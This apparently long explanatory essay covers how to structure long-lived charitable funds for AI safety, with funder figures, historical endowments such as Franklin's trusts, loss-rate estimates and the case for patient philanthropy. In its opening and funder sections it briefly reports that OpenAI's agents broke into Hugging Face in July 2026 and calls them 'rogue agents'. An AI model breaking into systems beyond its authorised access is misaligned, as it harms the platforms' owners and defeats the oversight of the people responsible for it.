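# How to structure long-lived philanthropic funds for AI safety

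## Who pays for AI safety work and how a charitable fund operates

AI safety is research, policy and other work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence systems. Governments and AI companies pay for part of it, and philanthropy funds much of the independent work. Wealthy people give money or company shares to charitable organisations, which make grants to research groups, think tanks, campaigners and individual researchers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, depends on such grants, including $36 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on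 Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

Most funders of AI safety work raise and give away money year by year. A donor can also set aside a sum to last for decades, on the theory that the work will still need funding in 2045. Such a fund has to preserve both its wealth and its purpose over that time, under managers the donor may never meet.

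### How a charitable fund works

A donor who gives property to a charitable fund no longer owns it. The fund's trustees (if it is a trust) or directors (if it is a corporation) control the property and have a legal duty to use it for the fund's stated purpose. They invest the assets, decide how much to spend each year (the payout), and choose the grant recipients or hire staff to choose them. The donor often sits on the board, but with the same duties as the other members.

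A charitable fund can take several legal forms. A charitable trust is property that trustees must use for a public purpose, and a court can enforce that duty. In US tax law, a private foundation is a charity, usually funded by one donor or family, that must pay out about 5% of its assets each year. A donor-advised fund, which is much less work to set up, is an account at a sponsoring charity. The charity owns the money, and the donor recommends grants.

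An endowment is money that a charity invests and spends from over many years, and the payout rate is the share of its assets that it spends in a year. At a 5% payout rate, a $1 billion endowment spends $50 million in its first year. If the investments earn 5% a year above inflation, the fund can keep that up more or less indefinitely. If they earn 3%, the fund has about 65% of its original buying power left after twenty years. Some donors choose a spend-down instead of a permanent fund, which means spending all the money by a set date and then closing.

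Donor intent is what the giver meant the money to do, as far as documents and conduct show it. In *Toward a Deeper Understanding of Donor Intent*, Moody and Peng (2025) point out that donors have wishes about strategy, geography, risk and the role of their descendants, among other things, as well as about cause, and that these wishes vary in how specific and how permanent they are. John D. Rockefeller gave his foundation the mission of serving the "well-being of mankind", which rules out almost nothing. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley directed that a multibillion-dollar trust should focus on the care of dogs, and the courts later let her trustees give more widely. Where a purpose has failed, a court can use cy-près, roughly "as close as possible", to redirect the gift to a similar purpose.

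### The funders in late 2026

Manifund, a platform through which donors fund AI safety projects, publishes a digest of the field's funders. The figures below come from the 1 November edition of that digest, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many are best guesses based on public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
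| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own plan, covering all catastrophic risks | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate | Shares in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target since removed from its website | Donors it advises |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | Its own upper limit | Origin not public in the bulletin |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Its own plan | More than a dozen donors |
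| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Its main round, plus smaller rounds to come | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communication to Manifund | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
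| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund together | about $7m | about $33m | Mixed | Mixed |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million for 2025. Both sums count some money twice, because funders in the table also give to each other. Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, which is still large for one funder.

The $1 billion is a budget, and part of it will go to other catastrophic risks such as pandemics. By the start of November, the two Coefficient funds that Manifund counted had published 88 grants for 2026, worth $287 million. Coefficient has also announced grants missing from its database: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together these grants come to about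 $527 million, with two months of the year left. Other grants may well make up the rest, since Coefficient publishes late and doesn't publish everything.

The OpenAI Foundation's row is the least certain. The foundation is the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, and it had published no list of its AI safety grants by November. The $250 million is extrapolated from statements that it was finalising more than $130 million of "AI resilience" grants in June and that it planned to put over $1 billion into all its programmes within a year. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item of 4 December, gives newer totals for the whole foundation, with $1 billion of commitments approved in eight months and several hundred million dollars paid out. Most of that is for purposes other than AI safety, such as disease research.

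Estimates for the smaller funders also vary widely. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected $350 million for Longview and $30 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026; by November the estimates were $200 million and $64 million. The table also includes some money for causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a count on the Effective Altruism Forum, classed about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money as AI work. Some promised money never arrives. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that this had happened, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

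Only some of these organisations are funds in the sense used on the previous pages. Longview mostly advises rich people, who make the grants themselves. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, part-time recommenders propose grants and a couple of donors pay for them. Coefficient mainly spends money from Moskovitz and Tuna. None of the organisations in the table is twenty years old, even counting earlier names, so they offer little evidence on how to build an organisation that lasts fifty years.

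### A few fortunes

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and his and Tuna's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away across all its causes. In 2026 Moskovitz also put $29 million into the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, alongside $34 million from Tallinn, and both men are backing Lightcone Commons. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, got $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025. So several funders that the table lists separately get money from the same two households.

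This affects which work gets funded. Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds outstanding grants that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, prefers not to make, which it gives as a reason the field needs more donors. According to the summer bulletin, AI's fame had not yet brought in much safety funding from people newly persuaded of the risk.

Tallinn's wealth comes from the software companies Kazaa and Skype, from cryptocurrency and from early stakes in AI companies. He has said that his recorded giving changes from year to year partly because of crypto prices and liquidity (how easily he can turn holdings into cash). He says he invests in AI and spends the proceeds on making it safer. He and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, in its first years.

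Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI. According to a New York Times report on its tax filing for 2025, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), its $167 billion consists of $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. The foundation began that year with about $14 million and gave away $41 million. Its recent $1 billion of commitments is 0.6% of the $167 billion. A private foundation of that size would have to pay out roughly $8 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation and has different obligations.

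More philanthropic money from AI is on the way. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). It ended its first day worth about $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), and its founders and many of its staff plan to give away part of their shares. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they spent 10% of it each year, 5% of that spending would equal the total in the table above. Nobody knows how much will reach AI safety. A scenario model in *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts with the $370 billion and subtracts shares that cannot be sold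 yet, money that donors are holding back, and money for other causes.

This makes the budget for scrutinizing AI companies depend on how much investors think those companies are worth. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises the worry that if AI shares fall, money for scrutiny will shrink just when scrutiny matters most. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so the older donors might not be able to fill the gap. A commenter on Chen's draft disagreed, suggesting that a crash might not matter much because funding would be worth far less in such a world, presumably because slower AI would mean less danger to prevent.

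Which of them is right depends on why the shares fall. If the technology stalls, the commenter has a point. But an AI company can also collapse because a rival beats it or, in one of Chen's examples, because the government shuts it down in favour of a competitor. AI development then continues at full speed, but the money is gone. Donors whose wealth is in one company, as it usually is for founders and early employees, should worry about this case most.

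### Two ways to fail

A long-lived fund can lose value because prices fall, a cryptocurrency it holds has few buyers at the quoted price, or trustees spend faster than the investments earn. It can also lose its purpose if the people in charge spend the money on things the donor did not choose. Mission drift is a lasting shift in a fund's spending away from its stated purpose that was not decided under the fund's own rules. A change that trustees make under those rules is adaptation, and a fund that lasts for decades will need some.

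The Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported AI safety researchers since 2017, closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed friction inside their parent organisation over grants to individuals and for policy work. They set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and $0.9 million to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The closure was a form of adaptation, or at least an orderly ending, because the people with authority over the fund made the decision openly and the money stayed in the field.

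Drift from a fund's purpose would be harder to spot because the boundaries of AI safety are vague. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme covers biological defence, cybersecurity, the safety of models and the effect of AI on young people. Schmidt Sciences funds some safety research within a larger AI programme that, according to Manifund, leans towards beneficial uses and faster progress. If a founder writes only that the money should "help AI go well", the trustees could move over thirty years from research on losing control of AI to speeding up AI for medicine without breaking any rule.

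Stricter rules can keep trustees to a fund's purpose but make the fund more likely to run out of money. A founder might forbid the trustees ever to sell the original AI shares, so that the fund keeps a vote in how the company behaves, but then the fund would fail if the company did. A rule that allows only cash and government bonds looks safer, but at a 5% payout rate the fund would probably dwindle. Letting the trustees sell, reinvest and respond to events addresses both problems, but it also lets them redirect the money. It may even give them a motive, because trustees who hold a billion dollars of an AI company's shares have a reason to go easy on that company when they choose grants.

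Some funders already give up money to avoid that last conflict. Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, but by default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their AI policy grants stay independent of any stake in the outcome. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Any earnings from the donated shares will buy mosquito nets rather than fund AI safety work. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, which shuts it out of the largest pool of new wealth in the field. Both policies look sensible for an organisation that works on AI policy, but a fund that starts with only AI shares cannot adopt either one without giving up its entire endowment.

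### The example fund

Suppose an early employee of an AI company sets up a fund in December 2026 to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. The fund has $1 billion on paper: $600 million in shares of that company, $200 million in one thinly traded cryptocurrency at its quoted price, and $200 million in cash. The shares are a concentrated holding, meaning that most of the fund's wealth is in one asset. If the fund spent 5% a year, or $50 million, it would fall between the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons in the table.

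Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose roughly 80% of their value within two years. One commenter felt the chance was "not that low" and reported that Claude's estimate was 10%, but nobody has a solid number. An 80% fall would reduce the example fund's $600 million of shares to $120 million. If the cryptocurrency also sold for only half its quoted price, the fund would have $420 million, and a 5% annual payout would drop from $50 million to $21 million. The fund's cash could cover the $29 million annual shortfall for almost seven years if the founder had kept it free for that.

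The founder's first decision is how fast to spend, because a fund that closes in ten years needs far less protection against drift than one meant to last for fifty. The founder then settles the wording of the purpose, the rules for changing it, and the legal form that makes the gift binding. These decisions have to come before the gift, since a donor cannot easily take the property back. The trustees must then accept and sell the cryptocurrency, decide how much of the company to keep and what to pay out each year, and choose who makes the grants. Somebody outside the fund also needs the information and the legal right to object if the money is misused. The founder will want to take time over the early steps, but $800 million of the $1 billion is in two assets that could lose half their value before the legal documents are finished.

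## What happened to earlier funds meant to last for generations

In a 1789 addition to his will, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia and asked each city to run the money as a charitable fund for 200 years. Both funds lasted the full term. They are unusually useful as evidence because Franklin wrote down how much he expected each one to hold after 100 years and after 200.

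### Franklin's two trusts

Franklin had nearly lost his first printing business when a backer ran out of money, and loans from two friends saved it. He wanted to help other young tradesmen in the same way, and *The Franklin Trust* (Vierling, 1923) quotes his terms in full. Each city would lend the money at 5% a year to married craftsmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship there. A borrower could have between £15 and £60, needed two respectable citizens as guarantors, and had to repay a tenth of the loan each year with interest. Unpaid managers would lend the repayments to new borrowers. In Boston, the managers were the elected town officers and the ministers of the oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches.

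After a century, each city would spend £100,000 on public works such as bridges, baths and aqueducts, and keep lending the rest. After two centuries, each city would get £1,061,000 to spend as it liked, and its state government would get £3 million.

Money that grows at 5% a year for 100 years multiplies by 1.05^100, or about 131.5. Franklin used 131, so £1,000 would become £131,000. Taking away £100,000 leaves £31,000, and multiplying by 131 again gives £4,061,000. The projection holds only if every pound is out on loan every year, every borrower repays, and the fund costs nothing to run.

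The table compares the forecast for each city's fund with the amount it actually held, using Vierling's rate of $4.87 to the pound. The later figures come from Schwartz's *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving* (2009).

| | Forecast per city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After about 100 years | $638,000 | $431,000 (January 1894) | about $100,000 (1890) |
| Kept for the second century | $151,000 | $102,000 | no figure |
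| After 200 years | $19.8m | $4.5m | $2m |

Vierling calculated that Boston's fund grew by 4.46% a year in its first century. That was half a point below the target, which left the fund 40% below the forecast after 100 years. Growth slowed to about 4% a year in the second century. US consumer prices rose roughly fifteenfold between 1894 and 1990, so the buying power of the money Boston kept back only tripled.

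Philadelphia's fund started with the same sum and terms as Boston's, and grew by about 3.1% a year in its first century. Boston's fund was more than four times as large as Philadelphia's in the early 1890s and a little over twice as large in 1990.

Other accounts give slightly different totals. *Let Us Give To Future*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes $5 million for Boston and $2.3 million for Philadelphia. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) puts the two funds together at $6.5 million in 1991, or 18% of the $36 million Franklin had planned (converted at a lower exchange rate than the table uses).

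The main reason was that the money didn't stay out on loan. Franklin had hoped that no part of it would "lie dead" or go to other purposes, but both happened. Officials in Philadelphia used some of the money to cover the city's debts, and officials in Boston spent some on building projects they favoured. Yenawine found that managers in both cities failed to keep lending and courts had to step in to stop abuses.

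The trusts also ran short of borrowers. In the first century they lent to hundreds of young tradesmen in each city, among them Charles Wells, a bricklayer who borrowed $100 in 1808 and became mayor of Boston in 1831. (Schwartz names a silversmith who borrowed $319 in Philadelphia in 1800, although Vierling had heard that the city spent its £1,000 straight away and never set up a fund.) Then factories replaced small workshops and apprenticeships died out, and by 1922 Boston had practically no eligible borrowers. Its trustees kept the fund in insurance policies. The trusts later widened their terms to cover study and technical training, and between 1962 and 1976 they lent $3.5 million to 1,749 young people, about $2,000 each. Lending officially ended with the trusts in 1990.

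Several parties fought over the money. In September 1890 Albert Bache, a navy paymaster descended from Franklin's daughter, asked a Philadelphia court to give it to Franklin's heirs, who argued that such a trust had no basis in English common law. They filed a similar claim in Boston nine days later. Both claims failed, the Philadelphia one after three years. The city of Boston then fought the state of Massachusetts over the first century's payout until 1906. During that dispute, in 1904, a Massachusetts court ruled that Boston's aldermen had no right to run the fund because they were not the legal successors of the town officers Franklin had named, and it appointed new trustees.

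Boston's payout finally went into a trade school, which enrolled its first class in 1908, helped by a matching gift of about $408,000 from the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie. In Philadelphia, most of the money for public works went to the Franklin Institute, a centre for science education. The same two institutions ended up with what was left in 1990, although the codicil had given that money to the cities and states to spend.

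Paying off city debts with a loan fund for apprentices was plainly mission drift. The school is easier to defend as adaptation, since Boston's treasurer argued at the time that it would take the place of the apprenticeship system, and Franklin had asked for public works. Franklin had defined his purpose precisely, and it lapsed in that form because eventually nobody fit his description. A founder who left money today for fellowships in one method of studying neural networks would run the same risk, probably within ten years rather than a hundred.

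### What changes when the donor dies

Franklin died before either city made a loan, so nobody can compare how the managers behaved during his life and after his death. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (Galle 2021) makes that comparison for thousands of American private foundations.

Public tax data don't show whether a foundation's donors are alive, so Galle used the *Foundation Directory*, a reference book on the larger foundations that includes this information. Galle took its records for 1960 to 1992 and its 1998 edition, and matched them where possible to tax returns, which were available for 1987 to 2012. The main comparison covers about 29,000 yearly records from some 6,200 foundations. Galle followed each foundation over time and measured what changed when its last living donor died, allowing for the foundation's age, the calendar year and trends in each state.

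Overhead, the share of spending that goes to salaries and administration instead of grants, rose by about 12%, or 2 percentage points from an average of 16.5%. The payout rate fell by about 7%, or 0.6 percentage points from an average of 9.1%. The 95% confidence intervals run from 3.8% to 20.8% for the rise in overhead and from 1.7% to 12.1% for the fall in payout, so the direction of both changes is fairly clear but their size is uncertain.

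These changes are modest. If the example fund spent $50 million a year, an extra 2 percentage points of overhead would cost it $1 million a year. If it were a private foundation already paying out the legal minimum of 5%, it could not legally lower its payout rate.

Galle's argument that the death caused the changes rests on timing. A foundation's size, mission and staff change slowly, whereas a donor can die in any year, so a jump soon after the death suggests that the death caused it. Galle also ran the same test on foundations that went from two living donors to one, and found no measurable effect. This supports the argument if what matters is having a living donor to watch the managers, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial rise or fall.

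The overhead result looks more reliable than the payout result. It held when Galle looked only at foundations that already paid their officers, which makes it less likely that the foundations were just replacing the donor's unpaid work. Administrative spending rose in absolute terms as well as as a share of the total. In the smaller sample with matched tax returns, the estimated rise in overhead was larger, at 23%. Galle could not rule out that some donors wanted higher overhead after their deaths to pay salaries to their heirs.

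In the same smaller sample, the payout effect was no longer statistically significant, though with only about 5,000 records it may have been hard to detect. Payout was also highest in the last one or two editions of the directory before the final donor died, and editions came out about three years apart. Galle thinks donors were hurrying to give while they still could. That seems right, but it means part of the fall afterwards was the end of a final burst of giving. A large bequest could also lower the payout rate for a while without any change in policy, because the assets arrive at once and grants take time to increase.

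None of this measures whether foundations drifted from their donors' causes. A foundation could let its overhead rise by 2 points and still fund what its donor wanted, or keep its overhead low and switch to an unrelated cause. Galle expects managers to stray further on causes than on costs, since outsiders can check costs more easily. That is a reasonable guess, but the study has no data on it. The data also don't show what the extra overhead bought. In a technical field like AI safety, a donor might have wanted the fund to pay expert staff to judge applications.

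### The dispute over how long endowments last

Foundations had to survive their first years to appear in Galle's data. Much of the separate debate over whether a typical endowment lasts at all has taken place online between Hanson, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, and the economist Philip Trammell.

Hanson had wondered why nobody copied Franklin. Branwen supplied some examples, most of which went badly:

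- Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of about £600,000 to grow until every living heir was dead. The lawsuits lasted 62 years and ate up much of the fortune. (This was for his descendants, not for charity.)
- Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, put $2.8 million into trusts of 500 and 1,000 years from 1936 onwards, for beneficiaries that included the state of Pennsylvania and a small college. In 1977 an economist told a court that the trusts would eventually "absolutely own the world". The trusts survived, but they had to pay out their income every year instead of letting it compound.
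- Anna C. Mott, a suffragette, left $1,000 for a hundred-year account, which gave the city of Toledo $215,000 in 2002.

Hanson concludes that plenty of people would give to the distant future if the law allowed it. That fits Holdeen's case well but Franklin's badly, because the courts upheld Franklin's trusts against his heirs and the money still fell far short.

*The Narrowing Circle*, Branwen's essay on moral progress, names "legal hostility" as the chief risk to very long trusts, ahead of inflation and taxes. Branwen was much more pessimistic in the comments on *A Rational Altruist Punch in the Stomach*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong about investing for 12,000 years, and judged the case for perpetual funds to be "completely non-existent". One estimate is that 99% of organisations die within a century. The Greek and Roman world had countless endowed temples and hospitals, and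 Branwen knows of none that survives. The Islamic world had many thousands of waqfs, perpetual endowments under Islamic law, and very few of them are left.

The essay and the LessWrong comment disagree even about the same case, the estate of Michigan lumber baron Wellington Burt. The essay counts it as a success because it grew from a few million dollars to $100 million. The comment counts it as a failure because, after inflation, it lost about three quarters of its value over nearly a century. The inflation-adjusted measure is the right one for a charity, since grant recipients have to pay today's prices.

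In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) argues that donors who care about the future as much as the present should usually invest most of their money and give later. That conclusion depends on funds lasting, so Trammell answered Branwen's objections, and Branwen replied on LessWrong.

Branwen's view that the vanished institutions were generally meant to be permanent is more convincing than Trammell's suggestion that many were not. Medieval donors paid for masses to be said every year until the Second Coming, and Islamic law did not let a founder set up a temporary waqf. The founders' purposes are less clear. Many used a waqf partly to support themselves and their families, so the end of a waqf was not always the end of a charity.

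Trammell's argument about counting is stronger. Suppose that conquests come at random, on average once in 200 years, and that each one wipes out every endowment in a region. A fund then has a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If that fund were split into a billion tiny ones, usually all of them would vanish, and a historian might conclude that the odds of survival were worse than one in a billion, when they were still 0.7%. Real endowments did fail in waves like this. Modern governments abolished waqfs or seized their property by law, and Henry VIII took the English monasteries within a few years. Branwen answered that the waqfs had separate managers and separate money, so the survival percentage still holds and correlation only affects the confidence interval. But this reply concedes most of Trammell's point, because thousands of failures with one cause provide little more evidence than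 a single observation, which makes the interval very wide.

They also disagree about size. Trammell says that perpetual funds are a bad idea only if the danger to them grows as they get richer. Branwen thinks it does, and points to the medieval Church, which owned about a quarter of England before the Crown took its land, and to Buddhist monasteries in Japan that became so strong that warlords attacked them. Neither has data on whether a fund of $1 billion is in more danger than one of $10 million. Holdeen's trusts show that a fund can attract lawsuits because of what it might own one day.

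Survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by its surviving members, has the opposite effect. NCFP's *Considering the Question of Perpetuity* (1999), a booklet for family foundations, gives the example of a hospice foundation in Wemding, Bavaria, that is more than 1,000 years old. Nobody knows how many Bavarian hospices of the same age closed. The Nobel Foundation, the Ford Foundation, Britain's National Fund, California's Buck Trust and the Barnes art collection are likewise familiar because they lasted long enough to attract praise or lawsuits. Branwen adds that estimates of investment returns have the same problem, since stock market histories rely on countries like the United States and leave out Tsarist Russia, where investors lost everything. Branwen suggests that 2% a year is a better guess for the twentieth century than the usual 7%.

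Some funds survived with their money intact but stopped serving their founders' purposes. William of Wykeham, Bishop of Winchester, founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, largely so that people would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered the college to keep them even if its income failed. The college has done very well financially, but according to a passage by Richard Dawkins that *The Narrowing Circle* quotes, it now has one chaplain and no clerks, and says two prayers a year for Wykeham.

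### Turning the record into a yearly loss rate

A founder needs a number to plan with, and the usual one is the loss rate, the yearly chance that a fund loses its assets or its purpose. Call it h, and assume it stays the same every year. After T years the share of funds still sound is S = e^(−hT), which rearranges to

h = −ln(S) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. If half of a group of funds are still sound after 50 years, then h = 0.693 / 50, or about 1.4% a year.

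"Sound" has to mean that a fund still has its money and still spends it on its purpose, so New College would count as a loss. The annual rates for the two kinds of loss add up. Suppose 80% of funds keep their money for 50 years, which is a loss of 0.4% a year, and 60% of those keep their purpose, which is a loss of 1.0% a year. Then 48% are still sound after 50 years, a combined loss of 1.5% a year (the rates appear to add up to 1.4% only because of rounding).

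The formula makes Branwen's ancient examples less alarming. Suppose the Roman world had 10,000 endowments and none survived the next 1,900 years. At a loss rate of only 0.5% a year, about one fund in 13,000 would last that long, so the loss of all 10,000 would not be surprising. At the same rate, a new fund has a 78% chance of surviving its first 50 years. The ancient record rules out very low loss rates, but it can't show how high the real one is.

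*Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from an estimate that nations have a 0.5% chance of ceasing to exist each year and suggests a similar rate for institutions. The estimate of 99% mortality in a century gives a much higher rate, 4.6% a year.

| Basis | Loss rate per year | Sound after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
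| Nations ceasing to exist | 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| Half of funds sound after 50 years | 1.4% | 87% | 76% | 50% |
| 99% of organisations gone in a century | 4.6% | 63% | 40% | 10% |

The bottom row is probably too high for an endowment because it includes ordinary businesses, which, unlike endowments, can fail when their customers leave. The top row is probably too low. A commenter on the Forum post pointed out that many old countries and institutions survived by changing their values wholesale, and that today's Catholic Church promotes quite different things from the eleventh-century Church. An AI safety fund that lasted in that way would have lost its purpose.

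Even with better data, the range would stay wide. If someone traced ten comparable funds from their founding and found five of them sound after 50 years, the estimated annual failure rate would be 1.4%, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.4% to 3.4%, and wider still if some of the failures shared a cause. The researcher would also have to list every comparable fund founded, including forgotten ones, and decide whether each change of direction was drift.

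The plausible range is therefore about 0.5% to 5% a year. For a well-run fund in a stable country, 1% to 2% seems a reasonable planning figure, though this is a judgement that no dataset directly supports. *Investing to Give*, a research report from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, is more optimistic. It accepts that drift and loss of ownership are real risks but argues that a well-designed fund can mostly avoid them. However, Franklin specified the borrowers, interest rate, guarantors and managers, and city officials still diverted the money, so good drafting alone doesn't justify assuming a rate at the bottom of the range.

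The uncertainty about the loss rate, h, matters because it affects whether waiting pays. Suppose $1 million is left invested for 50 years. If it earns 5% a year above inflation and the loss rate is 1.4%, there is a 50% chance of having about $11.5 million, for an expected value of $5.7 million. If it earns the 2% that Branwen suggests and the loss rate is 4.6%, there is a 10% chance of having $2.7 million, for an expected value of $270,000. Trammell and Branwen reach opposite conclusions largely because they disagree about the return and the loss rate, and there is too little historical evidence to settle either.

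The example fund faces a more immediate risk of similar size, a crash in AI shares, which would affect most of its wealth. The 10% estimate from the discussion of Chen's essay works out at 5.3% a year, more than the bottom row of the table. The trustees can mostly remove this risk, unlike conquest or drift, by selling the shares.

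## Deciding how fast to spend

A fund that spends everything in its first year has no time to lose the money or drift from its purpose. It also gives up decades of investment returns, and its trustees have to choose every grant with what people know in 2027. Patient philanthropy means investing money now in order to give a larger sum later. Trammell is its best-known advocate, and made the case at length in a podcast by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...*

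### The case for waiting

Trammell starts with interest rates. Suppose a safe investment returns 6% a year after inflation, and the cost of doing someone the same amount of good rises 4% a year because people are getting richer. A donor who waits a year can then do about 2% more good. If everyone were patient, people would save more until returns fell to 4% and waiting brought no gain. Returns stay higher because most people would rather have a benefit this year than next, and care less about their descendants than about themselves. A donor without these preferences can gain this 2% every year by waiting, which over a century multiplies the good done by 6.7.

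US shares returned a little over 7% a year after inflation over the past century, which doubles money about every decade and multiplies it about a thousandfold in a hundred years. For anything donors compete over, such as political influence, the fund's share of the world's wealth is a better measure of its growth. If returns beat economic growth by 2 percentage points a year, that share grows 52-fold in 200 years.

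Trammell also worked out a deliberately extreme case to answer people who say waiting is pointless because poverty will end. If investments earn 4.4% a year and incomes grow by 2%, then after 279 years the money is 165,000 times larger and a typical investor in a rich country is 250 times richer. If an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, as is usually assumed, giving the money to those future investors does slightly more good than giving the original sum to the poorest people today. Trammell doesn't recommend this. The case only puts a limit on how bad waiting can be, as long as the fund survives and the assumption about how much good an extra dollar does holds.

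Two other reasons to wait matter more for an AI safety fund. The first is that donors learn over time. Nobody in 1820 could have funded bed nets to prevent malaria, because nobody knew how it spread. The second is that chances to change the course of history come and go, so it helps to have money available when one arises. Trammell points out that a donor can believe this is the most important century in history and still invest for now, since money saved for fifty years could still be spent within it. Spending fast is justified only if the next ten years or so are unusually important.

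### When other donors pay for the same work

Most causes have several funders, who react to each other. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, modelled donors who care about the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest version, the impatient donors fund everything early on and the patient donors fund everything later. This gives the impatient donors an advantage, because they can spend quickly, knowing that the patient donors will cover the later years.

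Trammell advises a small patient donor to invest everything for a long time. Other people already fund the early years, so an extra dollar then adds little, while the later years might otherwise get almost nothing. The smaller the donor's share of total funding, the more this policy gains over copying everyone else's spending schedule. Once the patient donor is rich enough, it can also pay the others to slow down, for instance by promising to match whatever they spend on the cause twenty years from now.

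The theory depends on which donors are patient, and in AI safety these may be the newcomers. The OpenAI Foundation has committed 0.6% of its assets, and most of the money that Anthropic's founders and staff intend to give away is still unspent. If a good part of it eventually reaches AI safety, the 2030s will be well funded, and a small fund will do more good by spending early. Trammell accounted for this possibility. If there is a two-thirds chance that a large influx of like-minded money will make a saved fund worthless, the fund's expected value falls by two-thirds. Trammell considered such an influx unlikely in 2020, but it is much easier to imagine now that Anthropic is a public company.

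A promise of matching money can also lead other donors to spend sooner. The example fund could offer to match the first grants that new donors make in 2027 and 2028.

### Objections and replies

Many people think it wrong to hoard charitable money while others are in need. In *Pay It Forward?*, Galle (2016) complained that American foundations and similar bodies held about $1 trillion and spent only a tiny fraction of it each year while urgent needs went unmet. Early help can also bring further benefits, since a child who goes to school earns more and can pay for her own children's schooling.

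Trammell replies that helping early does more good than investing only if the benefits grow faster than investments for as long as the fund might last. People spend most of any extra income, and their gains then grow about as fast as the economy. If the benefits of one school had compounded at 7% for centuries, that school would now account for most of its region's economy.

This is convincing for schools but less so for research with a deadline. Some work has to happen in order, so ten times the money won't finish a ten-year project in one year. Trammell answers that there will always be another ten-year project to start later. That's true of medicine, but if the decisive period for AI ends in 2036, a ten-year project that starts in 2031 will finish too late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a strong AI safety community in China.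 That community matters most if AI takes longer to arrive, but it would probably take a long time to build, so delaying the work would still do harm.

Another objection is that a dead donor's instructions bind people who had no say in them and may know better. The Rhodes scholarships went only to men until a British law in the 1970s made it possible to change the terms. ScotsCare, a London charity, has helped poor Scots in the city for about 400 years, and Trammell notes that nobody can tell whether its founder cared about Scots in particular or just saw their poverty as a pressing problem of the time. Wiblin suggested giving a fund a broad purpose and having trustees choose their successors from a living community of thinkers. That would help, but a broader purpose makes it harder to show that trustees have strayed from it.

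One objection to patient funds is that the 52-fold growth in such a fund's share of the world's wealth would give a few trustees a lot of power. Trammell responds that if some donors don't save, donors with other values will. This gives each donor a reason to save, but it won't reassure anyone who would rather nobody saved this way.

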